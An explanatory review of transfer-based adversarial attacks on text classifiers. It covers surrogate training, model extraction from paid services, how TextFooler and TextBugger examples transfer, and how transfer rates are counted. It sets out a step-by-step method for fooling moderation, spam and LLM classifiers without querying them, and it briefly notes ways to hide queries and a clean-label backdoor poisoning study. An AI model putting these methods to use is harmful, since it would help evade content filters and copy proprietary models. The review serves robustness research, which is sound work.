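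An attacker can easily avoid altering web addresses. Sabir and colleagues' own attack, ReinforceBug, marks them as fixed before it starts, and it altered none. On the tweets, it succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.7% for TextFooler and 66.0% for TextBugger.

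## Surrogate and victim: how a transfer attack is set up

TextFooler and the black-box version of TextBugger choose each change by reading the victim's confidence scores. In a transfer attack, a model on the attacker's own computer supplies those scores, and the victim receives only the finished text. The attacker works through five steps:

1. Collect texts like the ones the victim classifies, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative.
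2. Train a surrogate model on them.
3. Run an attack on the surrogate, with as many queries as it takes.
4. Keep the altered texts that the surrogate labels wrongly.
5. Submit each of them once to the victim.

TextFooler and TextBugger can both perform step 3 without modification. The attacker can use TextBugger's white-box version because the surrogate's gradients are available even when the victim's are not. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, report that in earlier research, much of it on images, 30% to 70% of examples made in roughly this way fooled the target.

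Definitions of a transfer attack differ on whether the attacker may query the victim beforehand. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) assumes an attacker who has public labelled data and a surrogate but cannot query the victim at all. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, rules out queries only while the attacker is generating the examples, so the attacker may first use the victim's outputs to train the surrogate.

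### Why an attacker would work without the victim's scores

Many services limit queries, and TextFooler performs poorly under a limit. *SEP-Attack* allowed it 100 queries per text against BERT, and TextFooler succeeded on 47.1% of the short MR texts but only 7.1% of IMDB reviews. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so the queries run out before TextFooler has finished ranking the words. TextBugger, which scores fewer words, succeeded on 13.6% of the reviews.

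A query attack is also easy to notice, since it sends hundreds of near-identical versions of one text. Neither TextFooler nor TextBugger works on a service that returns only labels. Saving money is a weaker reason to use a transfer attack, since the 1,134 queries that TextFooler needs for an average IMDB review would cost little more than a dollar at Google's 2021 price of about $1 per 1,000 queries.

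But the attacker doesn't know whether an example will work before using it. Katzir and Elovici give the case of someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low. They conclude that researchers have exaggerated the threat from transfer attacks. Their argument is weaker for spam, because someone sending thousands of messages loses almost nothing when one fails.

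### Where the surrogate comes from

| Source of the surrogate | Queries to the victim beforehand | What the attacker assumes about the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Public labelled data | None | It does the same task with the same labels, and learned from similar texts |
| Texts labelled by the victim | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands | It accepts queries from outsiders and returns at least a label |
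| A few unlabelled texts, sorted into groups | 50 in one experiment | Its labels fall into a few broad groups |
| A ready-made public model | None | It relies on much the same words as the public model |

A surrogate trained on public data can be a poor match for the victim in ways the attacker cannot check. For example, a moderation service may define "toxic" differently from the Kaggle dataset. Experiments often avoid this problem by training both models on the same data, as *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* did with its main surrogate. Their results may overstate the success of an attacker who has to guess what the victim was trained on.

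### Training on the victim's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the idea of training the surrogate on the victim's own labels. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a classifier on them. The classifier was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels. Then, acting as an attacker with no access to those images, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.

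They asked the classifier to label the 100 drawings and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then worked out which small changes to each drawing would most affect the surrogate's score for that label, made those changes, and had the classifier label the new images. Each round doubled the training set, which held 6,400 images after six rounds. Images of random noise did not work as training data.

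A good surrogate doesn't need to be very accurate. The one Papernot and colleagues built was 67.00% accurate, but the MetaMind classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the images they crafted on it. When they started from 150 digits in the standard test set instead of their own drawings, it mislabelled 84.24%. With 800 queries and a much simpler surrogate, they crafted examples that a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabelled 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. In a test on traffic signs, the least accurate of three surrogates produced examples that transferred at least as well as the others'.

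Papernot and colleagues also found that adversarial images transfer more often if the attacker keeps altering them after the surrogate's label has changed. With one crafting method, the average transfer rate rose from 14.70% to 55.53% when they altered 29% of the pixels instead of 7%. TextFooler and TextBugger stop at the first wrong label, when the surrogate may be only 51% confident in it, so a slightly different victim could easily still label the text correctly. An attacker could keep replacing words to make the surrogate more confident in the wrong label, but this would alter the text more heavily.

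### Copying a text classifier

An attacker cannot alter words in such small steps, so He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, used real texts from other sources instead. They trained four BERT classifiers to stand in for paid services, then queried the news classifier with articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other three with Amazon reviews. To copy each classifier, they trained a public version of BERT on the confidence scores that classifier returned, a method called model extraction.

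A budget of 1× in the table means as many queries as the victim had training texts. The Trustpilot and Yelp models classify sentiment, and the AG News and blog models classify topics. The transfer figures are for a white-box attack that uses the surrogate's gradients to choose words and then misspells them.

| Dataset | Queries at 1× | Google price | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy at 0.1× / 1× / 5× | Victim's error rate on altered texts at 1× / 5× |
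|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 22,142 | $22.1 | 85.5% | 80.0% / 85.3% / 85.8% | 48.6% / 47.3% |
| Yelp | 520,000 | $520.0 | 95.6% | 92.4% / 94.1% / 95.0% | 35.5% / 43.3% |
| AG News | 112,000 | $112.0 | 94.5% | 89.1% / 90.5% / 92.3% | 47.5% / 53.6% |
| Blog posts | 7,098 | $7.1 | 97.1% | 36.8% / 88.2% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 76.5% |

For three of the four datasets, a tenth of the queries was enough to train a fairly accurate copy. The exception was the blog model, whose copy had to learn ten blog topics from only about 710 Amazon reviews. He et al. measured transfer only at the two larger query budgets. They also tried crafting the adversarial examples with TextFooler and TextBugger, and both were less effective than the white-box attack in every test.

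Extraction uses many queries at the start, but the attacker can then craft any number of examples without sending more. In Jin and colleagues' tests, TextFooler sent BERT 357 queries per AG News text, so it would pass 112,000 queries after about 314 texts. An attacker with fewer texts would use fewer queries and succeed more often by attacking the victim directly. Extraction also looks less suspicious, because its queries are ordinary articles and reviews rather than hundreds of versions of one text. Papernot and colleagues add that several users could share the queries to make them harder to detect.

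Hiding the confidence scores weakened this attack without stopping it. When the victim returned only labels, its error rate on the altered texts fell by 8 to 15 points, reaching 33.0% on AG News. Adding moderate random noise to the scores lowered the AG News error rate to 35.4% and barely affected the victim's own accuracy, but it did not help on Trustpilot. Stronger noise cut the AG News error rate to 20.0% but also reduced the victim's own accuracy to 76.4%.

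The main experiment also assumes that the attacker has guessed the victim's design, since both models started from BERT. When He and colleagues replaced the AG News victim with RoBERTa-large, a related but larger model, the surrogate was almost as accurate as before (89.7%), but the victim's error rate on the altered texts fell from 47.5% to 27.7%. A copy can therefore match the victim on ordinary texts and still have different weaknesses.

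*DaST* (2020) describes a way to train a surrogate for an image classifier without any real data. A second network generates the images, and the victim labels them.

### When the victim's labels change

Extraction normally assumes a fixed list of labels. But a large language model may answer "happy" when the list offered only "joy", and some classifiers give one text several labels. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, avoid this assumption by replacing the victim's labels with broader ones. They ask the victim to label 50 texts, turn each text and its labels into a vector, and use a clustering algorithm to sort the vectors into three groups. They then train the surrogate to predict a text's group.

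The attacker finds the group furthest from the text in meaning, then replaces words with synonyms that make the surrogate more confident in that group, until the surrogate's prediction changes or the text becomes too different from the original. With one submission per text, this changed GPT-4o's label for 40.8% of a set of emotional tweets. With five different versions of each text, at least one succeeded for 63.7% of the tweets. If every version had an independent 40.8% chance of success, the figure would have been about 93%. Either the lower-ranked versions are weaker, or versions of the same text tend to fail together.

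These results are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues count any change in a language model's label as a success, so on their other dataset, which has five grades of sentiment, a move from "negative" to "very negative" counts. Their surrogate also had very little training, only six parameter updates from three passes through 50 texts in batches of 32. Even so, it did better than a ready-made Claude model, which had a success rate about 23 points lower on average when used as the surrogate for the GPT models. They did not test random synonyms, so it is unclear how much of the success depended on what the surrogate had learned.

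### Ready-made surrogates

An attacker can download a public model instead of training a surrogate. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, counted more than 474 IMDB-trained models on Hugging Face. They rank words with LIME, which tests many variations of a text to estimate how much each word contributes to a model's prediction. They replace the top-ranked words with synonyms from WordNet and keep the versions that fool at least half of a set of public models.

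There is very little evidence for this method. Chiramal and Soh give successful examples for only three original texts, and show transfer to three new models for only one of them, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." When "Poor" was changed to "short", all three models changed their label from negative to positive, one of them with a confidence of only 50.2%. In another example, a "poor" credit history became a "short" one, which means something different to a lender. The paper shows that such a transfer can happen, but gives almost no evidence of how often it does.

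### Hybrids and fixed rules

Some attacks use a surrogate to rank words but still query the victim to choose synonyms. In *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020), a network learns which words matter by training on a similar dataset, such as Yelp reviews when the victim classifies film reviews. The rest of the attack follows TextFooler.

This reduced the average number of queries against BERT on IMDB from 980.5 to 873.5, with about the same after-attack accuracy. Skipping the ranking should have saved around 215 queries, one per word. About half of that saving was lost, probably because the borrowed ranking was less accurate, so the attack had to change 22 words instead of 18.7. On the short MR texts, it used slightly more queries than TextFooler. Maheshwary and colleagues' method saved more, but it also reduced the number of synonyms to test. Neither method is a transfer attack,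 since both need the victim's confidence scores for every text.

At the other extreme, an attacker can apply fixed replacement rules, such as always changing "keep" to "preserve", without running any model. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) derived such rules from examples that had fooled many models.

### What a transfer rate counts

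Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the most common definition, which they call the fooling rate:

transfer rate = examples that fool both models / examples that fool the surrogate

The victim doesn't have to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. If the surrogate labels an altered sports article "business" and the victim labels it "world", the example has transferred.

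Other definitions can give very different figures for the same experiment. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 reviews, of which the surrogate labels 900 correctly. TextFooler alters all 900 and fools the surrogate on 600. The victim mislabels 240 of those 600 and 45 of the other 300. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Fooled both models, out of those that fooled the surrogate (240 / 600) | 40.0% |
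| Fooled both models, out of all the reviews (240 / 1,000) | 24.0% |
| Mislabelled by the victim, out of all the altered reviews (285 / 900) | 31.7% |
| Fooled both models, leaving out reviews that the victim had already mislabelled (200 / 552) | 36.2% |

The last row leaves out the 48 of the 600 reviews that the victim had mislabelled before TextFooler changed anything. The victim still mislabelled 40 of them afterwards, but those 40 are not successes for the attacker, so the count falls to 200 out of 552.

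Papernot and colleagues used the third kind of calculation, dividing by all 10,000 images they had altered. Ordinary mistakes could explain only a small part of their results, because the Amazon and Google classifiers were both about 92% accurate on unaltered images. Xuanli He and colleagues also report the victim's error rate on altered texts, but don't say whether they left out texts that the victim had mislabelled before they were altered. This could matter for Trustpilot, where the victim was wrong on 14.5% of unaltered reviews.

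*SEP-Attack* instead counts a text as a success if any of ten altered versions fools the victim. If each version had an independent 20% chance of fooling the victim, the attack would succeed on 89% of texts.

### How much comes from chance

Even the corrected figure of 36.2% doesn't show that the surrogate was useful, because some victims change their label after almost any alteration. The attacker could test this by replacing the same number of words in the 552 reviews with random synonyms. If that fooled the victim on 66 of them, or 12.0%, the surrogate would account for about 24 points of the original 40.

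*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020) includes a control of this kind for classifiers that label memes from their image and text. Light random edits to the text changed the classifiers' labels for 9% to 15% of the memes they had labelled correctly. Edits of the same size, guided by a similar model trained on the same data, changed 16% to 19%. Random edits could therefore account for most of the apparent transfer. The effect may differ for text-only classifiers.

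Victims also differ in how easily any surrogate can fool them. Yuan and colleagues correct for this with a base rate, which is how often examples crafted on one copy of the victim fool a second copy trained with the same design and data but different random starting parameters. In their illustration, examples from a model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, while the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B. C is a better surrogate for B than for A, despite the lower raw rate, because it falls 10 points short of B's base rate and 20 points short of A's.

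The base rate approximates how well a single surrogate could do if the attacker knew everything about the victim except its random initialization. Yuan and colleagues exceeded it for some victims by crafting examples on several models at once, so it is not a strict upper limit.

Katzir and Elovici looked at individual examples in the same setting. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims on handwritten digits, changing only the random start between models. They then crafted 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images and recorded the share of victims that each version fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points among versions of the same image, but 18 points across all the images. If texts behave the same way, an attacker whose first version fails would do better to try a different text than to craft another version of the same one.

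## How often TextFooler and TextBugger examples transfer

In most published tests, fewer than half of the TextFooler and TextBugger examples made on a surrogate also fooled the victim. Reported rates range from about 4% to 54%, depending on the task, the pair of models, and how the researchers handled texts that the victim would have mislabelled anyway.

### TextFooler's results on IMDB and SNLI

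Jin and colleagues collected TextFooler examples that had fooled one model and measured how accurately other models, the victims, labelled them. On SNLI, they used BERT, ESIM and InferSent, another sentence-comparison model older than BERT. The table converts the victims' accuracy into the share of examples they mislabelled. The last column shows each victim's error rate on the unaltered test set.

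| Dataset | Victim | Surrogate | Victim's accuracy on the examples | Examples mislabelled | Unaltered texts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | WordLSTM | 74.9% | 25.1% | 10.3% |
| IMDB | WordCNN | BERT | 84.1% | 15.9% | 10.3% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN | 84.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | BERT | 85.1% | 14.9% | 8.8% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN | 90.2% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
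| IMDB | BERT | WordLSTM | 87.9% | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM | 49.4% | 50.6% | 15.4% |
| SNLI | InferSent | BERT | 58.2% | 41.8% | 15.4% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent | 62.7% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 54.6% | 45.4% | 12.0% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent | 67.7% | 32.3% | 9.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 59.3% | 40.7% | 9.3% |

The IMDB transfer rates are low, and ordinary mistakes could explain much of them. BERT mislabelled 9.8% of the examples made on the WordCNN, but it also mislabels 7.8% of unaltered reviews. Jin and colleagues don't say whether they removed reviews that BERT had already mislabelled before the attack. If they didn't, the attack may account for only about two of the 9.8 points. When TextFooler could query BERT directly, it succeeded on 85.0% of IMDB reviews.

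Subtracting the ordinary error rate is a rough correction that probably removes too much. An adversarial example normally starts from a text that the surrogate labelled correctly. Such texts tend to be easier than average, so the victim's error rate on them is probably lower than on the whole test set.

On SNLI, ordinary mistakes could explain between 23% and 37% of the victim models' errors, so most of the effect must have another cause. Jin and colleagues note that examples transfer better on this kind of task. The attack rewrites a larger share of each text on SNLI, since replacing one or two words changes an eighth to a quarter of an eight-word hypothesis. It is also more likely to change the correct label.

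### Whether BERT makes the best surrogate

Jin and colleagues conclude that examples made on the more accurate model, BERT, transfer best. Their own table mostly contradicts this. A fair comparison keeps the victim the same and changes only the surrogate, which is possible for the four victims other than BERT:

- Against the WordCNN, the WordLSTM's examples did better than BERT's (25.1% and 15.9%).
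- Against the WordLSTM, the WordCNN's examples did very slightly better than BERT's (15.1% and 14.9%), a difference small enough to be chance.
- Against InferSent, ESIM's examples did better than BERT's (50.6% and 41.8%).
- Against ESIM, BERT's examples did better than InferSent's (45.4% and 37.3%).

Averaging each surrogate's results doesn't support the claim either. BERT comes second on both datasets, even though it has the advantage of being the only surrogate whose average leaves out attacks on BERT. The table instead supports the conclusion that BERT is the hardest victim, since examples from all four of the other surrogates fooled BERT less often than they fooled the remaining model.

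### TextBugger's results on online services

Li and colleagues used the white-box version of TextBugger to make examples against their own logistic regression, convolutional network and LSTM, then tried each model's examples on the other two models and on several services. Examples from the black-box version might transfer at different rates.

The share of examples that transferred was 14.5% to 31.4% on IMDB, 16.5% to 39.5% on MR and 21.5% to 54.3% on toxic comments. The table shows results for some of the services, and its last column gives TextBugger's success rate when it could query the service directly.

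| Dataset | Victim | Unaltered texts mislabelled | From logistic regression | From convolutional network | From LSTM | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Microsoft Azure | 10.4% | 24.8% | 31.4% | 26.7% | 100.0% |
| IMDB | Amazon Comprehend | 24.7% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 100.0% |
| IMDB | Google Cloud NLP | 14.7% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 27.4% | 70.1% |
| MR | Microsoft Azure | 32.5% | 39.5% | 28.2% | 17.7% | 96.8% |
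| MR | Amazon Comprehend | 26.1% | 29.8% | 20.5% | 18.7% | 95.7% |
| MR | Facebook fastText | 10.5% | 19.8% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 65.5% |
| Toxic comments | ParallelDots | 27.6% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 28.1% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Aylien | 25.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 31.4% | 68.4% |
| Toxic comments | Google Perspective | 1.3% | 38.1% | 26.4% | 23.1% | 60.1% |

On MR and toxic comments, the highest rates are for Azure, ParallelDots and Aylien, which already misjudged more than a quarter of unaltered texts. Li and colleagues probably avoided the problem in TextFooler's IMDB results by counting only texts that the service had labelled correctly at first, although they don't say so. On MR, for example, Azure misjudged 32.5% of unaltered texts but only 17.7% of the examples made on the LSTM. If they had counted ordinary mistakes as successes, these figures would mean that TextBugger made Azure much more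 accurate.

A weak classifier may be easy to fool. A service that misclassifies a quarter of texts probably gets many others right only by a narrow margin, so almost any edit could change the result. The Perspective result is therefore better evidence of transfer than the higher rates for ParallelDots and Aylien. Perspective misclassified only 1.3% of unaltered comments, but 23.1% to 38.1% of TextBugger's examples. On IMDB, the highest rate was also for a fairly accurate service, Azure, which misclassified only 10.4% of unaltered reviews.

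Random changes fooled Li and colleagues' own models on no more than 2.7% of texts, while examples made on one of those models fooled another 14.5% to 35.6% of the time. This difference also helps to rule out chance as the explanation for the transfer. The researchers don't report a similar test for the online services.

The most accurate surrogate was not always the best one here either. The averages below cover the same five services for each surrogate.

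| Dataset | Logistic regression | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 18.4% | 23.7% | 25.9% |
| MR | 28.6% | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| Toxic comments | 40.7% | 36.5% | 27.0% |

On MR, the less accurate the surrogate, the better its examples transferred. Logistic regression's examples transferred best, although it labelled only 73.7% of unaltered MR texts correctly, compared with 80.1% for the LSTM. The IMDB averages may contain an error, because the paper reports the same rates (14.5% and 21.2%) for the LSTM and IBM's service when they were attacked with examples from the other two surrogates. One column may be a partial copy of the other.

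### Stopping at the decision boundary

Xu and colleagues compared how well three attacks transfer to BERT. They made the examples on three surrogate models, two LSTMs and a convolutional network, after adjusting the attacks to do similar damage to the surrogate. TextFooler's examples lowered BERT's accuracy least, HotFlip's lowered it more, and TYC's lowered it most. TYC is a white-box attack from 2019 that uses gradients to find replacement words and swaps them in one at a time.

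When Xu and colleagues read TextFooler's examples, they found that the surrogate's scores for the two labels were often very close. TextFooler stops as soon as the surrogate predicts a wrong label, which leaves the text just past the surrogate's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Another model's boundary may lie slightly further on, so the same text may not fool it.

Suppose a surrogate and a victim classify a review as negative with confidence scores of 0.93 and 0.95. After three replacements, the surrogate's score falls to 0.49 and TextFooler stops. The victim gives slightly more weight to a word that TextFooler didn't replace, so its score is still 0.58 and its label doesn't change. If the attacker replaced two more words and lowered the surrogate's score to 0.20, the victim's label would probably change too. These numbers are invented, but Papernot and colleagues saw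 the same effect with images.

TextFooler makes this worse by choosing the closest synonym at the last step, because another synonym might have moved the text further past the boundary.

An experiment by Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, supports the explanation more directly. They made examples on models trained to classify Amazon reviews, then tried them on the same models with dropout switched on. Dropout randomly disables some of a network's internal signals, here 10%, each time it runs. It doesn't change the learned parameters, so the victim was almost the same model as the surrogate.

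All of the examples fooled the unmodified models, by construction. With dropout on, TextFooler's examples fooled the four models tested only 43% to 56% of the time, and TextBugger's 46% to 56%, even though Shen and colleagues had set the attacks to continue until the wrong label's confidence passed 0.6. Many examples must therefore depend on small details of one model's calculations.

The boundary may not be the whole reason for TextFooler's poor result against BERT, because the three attacks also changed very different amounts of text. Xu and colleagues measured word overlap with the original on a scale of 0 to 100. In one test on short Yelp reviews, where the attacks cut the surrogate's accuracy to about 75%, TextFooler scored 88.5, HotFlip 80.0 and TYC 41.2. The attacks that kept more of the original words transferred less well. TYC's examples may have fooled BERT more often because they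 had lost more of the original content, in which case many of them were not valid adversarial examples.

### When the correct label has changed

A transfer rate can also be too high because the attack has changed the text's correct label, as TextFooler arguably did when it produced "terribly jointed portrayals". A good victim model will then change its prediction too, and the experiment will count this correct answer as a successful transfer. This problem grows as the victim gets better, whereas ordinary mistakes mostly inflate the rates of weak victims.

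Suppose a share c of the examples have a new correct label, and the victim moves away from the old label on a share a of these. If t is the transfer rate among the remaining, valid examples, then

measured transfer rate = (1 − c) × t + c × a

With c = 15%, a = 90% and t = 20%, the measured rate is 17.0% + 13.5%, or 30.5%. The attack would appear to transfer about 1.5 times as often as it really does. With a perfect victim, t would be zero and a would be 100%, but the measured rate would still be 15%.

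This matters most for TextFooler's results on SNLI, where human judges gave the altered sentences a different label 15% of the time. Changed labels and the victim's usual mistakes could together explain up to 30 of the 41.8 points for examples transferred from BERT to InferSent. The problem is less of a concern for TextBugger's rates, because people labelled its altered texts correctly almost as often as the originals.

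*DecisionRobust* (2026) describes a test in which altered texts chosen for one model, Jev, were given unchanged to five others. The figures below are for 50 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, before and after a check on whether the alterations had kept the meaning.

| Model | Success rate before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (surrogate) | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% |
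| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% |

The check removed about a fifth of the successes against Jev but half to three-quarters of those against the other models. One would expect this if a text with a changed meaning fools almost any model, while a valid example often works only on the model it was made for. A sentence counts as a success if any of several attacks worked, so the rates are higher than a single attack would achieve and don't measure TextFooler or TextBugger separately.

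The size of the effect also depends on the task. On PromptShield, a dataset for detecting malicious instructions, the check left KEV's rate unchanged at 13.8% and reduced AutoTrust's only from 25.6% to 18.6%.

### Tests on newer models

In another test, Shen and colleagues trained two models on the same data and moved examples from one to the other. On Amazon reviews, 47.2% of TextBugger's examples and 41.3% of TextFooler's transferred. On Enron emails, which the models had to sort into spam and non-spam, the rates were 39.6% and 29.5%. (The paper's prose attributes the 29% to TextBugger and a Twitter dataset, but its table gives it to TextFooler and Enron.)

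TextBugger transferred better than TextFooler in both of these tests, although it is often the weaker attack when it can query the victim. An attack's direct success rate is thus a poor guide to how well it will transfer. Against the same researchers' fine-tuned BERT model for Amazon reviews, TextFooler succeeded directly on 47.5% of texts and TextBugger on 38.1%. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, reports a wider gap for an undefended BERT on SST-2, with 92.8% for TextFooler and 69.4% for TextBugger.

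*VertAttack* (2024), which introduces an attack that writes words vertically, also tests TextBugger on BERT and two related models: RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more training, and ALBERT, which is smaller and reuses parameters. The 1,000 texts came from the same film-review collection as MR. When TextBugger could query the victim, it cut average accuracy to 33.5%. Transferred examples cut it only to 78.1%, about eight points below the average on unaltered texts.

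Transfer varied greatly with the pair of models. Examples made on RoBERTa lowered ALBERT's accuracy from 84.8% to 56.9%, but BERT's only from 85.4% to 74.1%. Examples made on ALBERT didn't lower accuracy. RoBERTa scored higher on them (91.6%) than on the original texts (88.6%), perhaps because the calculation left out difficult texts that ALBERT had mislabelled from the start.

The figures for examples made on BERT seem wrong, because they are identical to those for another attack, BERT-Attack, and don't fit the stated average of 78.1%. That average implies that ALBERT and RoBERTa kept about 80% accuracy on these examples.

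These accuracies can't be compared directly with a transfer rate, because they seem to include texts on which TextBugger had failed to fool the surrogate. TextBugger fooled RoBERTa on about half of the texts. If all the additional mistakes by the other two models were on that half, about 22% of the examples that fooled RoBERTa would transfer to BERT and about 55% to ALBERT.

The lowest rates come from a test that gave the attacker less information about the victim. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) made TextFooler examples on BERT and tried them on a convolutional network trained on different data for the same task. The examples succeeded 37.0% of the time on toxic comments, but only 6.8% on texts containing sensitive information, 4.9% on spam and 4.4% on disinformation. The rate for toxic comments may be higher partly because replacing an insult with a milder synonym can make a comment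 inoffensive, in which case "not toxic" is the correct label.

Na and colleagues also tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but only with their own attack and one other attack, so their results don't show how well TextFooler's examples would transfer to either model.

Even a transfer rate of 4% can be useful to an attacker who has almost no access to the victim model. When Na and colleagues limited TextFooler to ten queries per text against BERT, it succeeded on 0.2% of the toxic comments and on none of the texts in the other three datasets.

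## What makes an example transfer: shared model traits, ensembles and replacement rules

Transfer rates depend heavily on the choice of surrogate and victim models. To find out why, Yuan and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of 63 text classifiers and tested them on the others.

### Which differences matter most

Sixty of the models combine one of three network designs with one of six kinds of input. The designs are an LSTM, a convolutional network and a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions. They have one, two or four layers, and some of the convolutional networks have six. Four of the inputs are word vectors, which either start at random or come from the ready-made embeddings GloVe, word2vec or fastText. The other two are single characters and ELMo, a pre-trained network that computes each word's vector from its letters and the surrounding words. The remaining three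 models are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

Yuan and colleagues trained the models on AG News and MR. They attacked the models with PWWS and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, not with TextFooler, and allowed only WordNet synonyms with the same part of speech as replacements. For each model, they attacked 1,000 test texts and tried 500 of the successful adversarial examples on the other models.

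They then varied one feature at a time. For example, when the victim was a two-layer LSTM with random word vectors, they measured the effect of architecture using examples from a BiLSTM and a convolutional network with the same depth and input. They measured the effect of the embedding using examples from two-layer LSTMs with GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors.

The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the victim's base rate, the transfer rate for examples made on a second copy of the victim.

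| Feature that differs | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, genetic attack | MR, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Design | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns. With PWWS, the attacker loses four to six times as many points from a difference in tokenization as from a difference in depth. With the genetic attack, the attacker loses less than 5 points from any of the differences, and on AG News the four losses are within 2 points of each other. An attacker who uses the genetic attack would therefore gain little from matching the victim on any one of these features. The paper doesn't discuss why the two attacks differ so much.

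The ranking also depends on which variants the researchers included, because going from words to characters is a much larger change than going from one layer to four. The experiment can't isolate the effect of word pieces, because only BERT and its two relatives use them, and those models also differ from the rest in design and pre-training.

### What a shared dictionary does

One example in the paper suggests why tokenization matters so much. Yuan and colleagues took a news item that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update", replaced "Storage" with each of eight synonyms, and measured how far each synonym lowered the score for the correct label in 21 of the models.

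Within each of the 12 word-based models, five of the synonyms, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had the same effect. Probably none of the five was in the model's dictionary, so the model received the same "unknown" vector for each. A rare synonym can work like a misspelling and hide the original word from every model with a similar dictionary. The three character-based models have no such dictionary, and two of them reacted differently to most of the synonyms.

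The synonym "depot" lowered the score the most in nine of the 12 word-based models. In BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, no synonym lowered it by more than about 2%. This is only one news item, but it shows how a replacement can work against many word-based models and have almost no effect on the other three.

### Hard victims and good surrogates

The next table averages the transfer rates that Yuan and colleagues report for PWWS on AG News. The "surrogate" and "victim" columns exclude pairs in which both models take the same kind of input.

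| Input | Average rate as surrogate | Average rate as victim | Rate between models with this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random vectors | 32.7% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
| Words, GloVe | 36.5% | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| Words, word2vec | 34.1% | 40.3% | 47.2% |
| Words, fastText | 35.4% | 40.0% | 48.8% |
| Characters | 24.9% | 24.3% | 38.6% |
| ELMo | 34.4% | 33.4% | 67.9% |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | 35.1% | 17.9% | 39.6% |

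On average, BERT and its relatives were the hardest models to fool, followed by character-based models. Character-based models were also the worst surrogates, while the BERT family was among the better ones. Yuan and colleagues write that examples from the BERT family transfer slightly worse than others, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

They also conclude that pre-training makes a victim model more robust, even when only the word vectors are pre-trained. The figures support this for the BERT family and, to a lesser degree, for ELMo and GloVe. Models with word2vec or fastText vectors were almost as easy to fool as models with random ones.

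Transfer was most frequent between models that both use ELMo, probably because they contain the same pre-trained network. An attacker who can guess which public model the victim's owner started from may therefore have a large advantage. Xuanli He and colleagues' extraction experiment is consistent with this, since examples made on a copy of BERT worked much less often when the victim started from RoBERTa-large.

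Swapping the surrogate and the victim can change how often examples transfer. Examples from LSTMs fooled the BERT family 19.0% of the time, while examples from the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. LSTMs are easier to fool in general, but that doesn't account for the whole difference. LSTM examples fooled BERT-family models 20.6 percentage points less often than examples from other members of that family did, while BERT-family examples fooled LSTMs only 9.1 points less often than examples from other LSTMs did.

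Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT and its relatives spread their attention over more words, so replacing a few has less effect. Most of the other models relied on a few keywords, which in the news item were "Storage", "servers" and "HP". An attack on an LSTM can stop once it has replaced enough keywords. An attack on BERT probably has to replace other words as well, and the resulting changes may be more than enough to fool an LSTM.

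Results for one surrogate, a two-layer LSTM with word2vec vectors, show the overall pattern. Its examples fooled word-based BiLSTMs with two or four layers 41% to 47% of the time, word-based convolutional networks 30% to 36%, ALBERT 19%, RoBERTa 17% and BERT 12%.

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for attacks that plant altered texts in the victim's training data. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, worked well as surrogates for one another. An LSTM surrogate was generally less effective against them, particularly on IMDB.

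### Attacking several models at once

A replacement that fools one surrogate may exploit a quirk of that model. An attacker can reduce this risk by attacking an ensemble, which averages several models.

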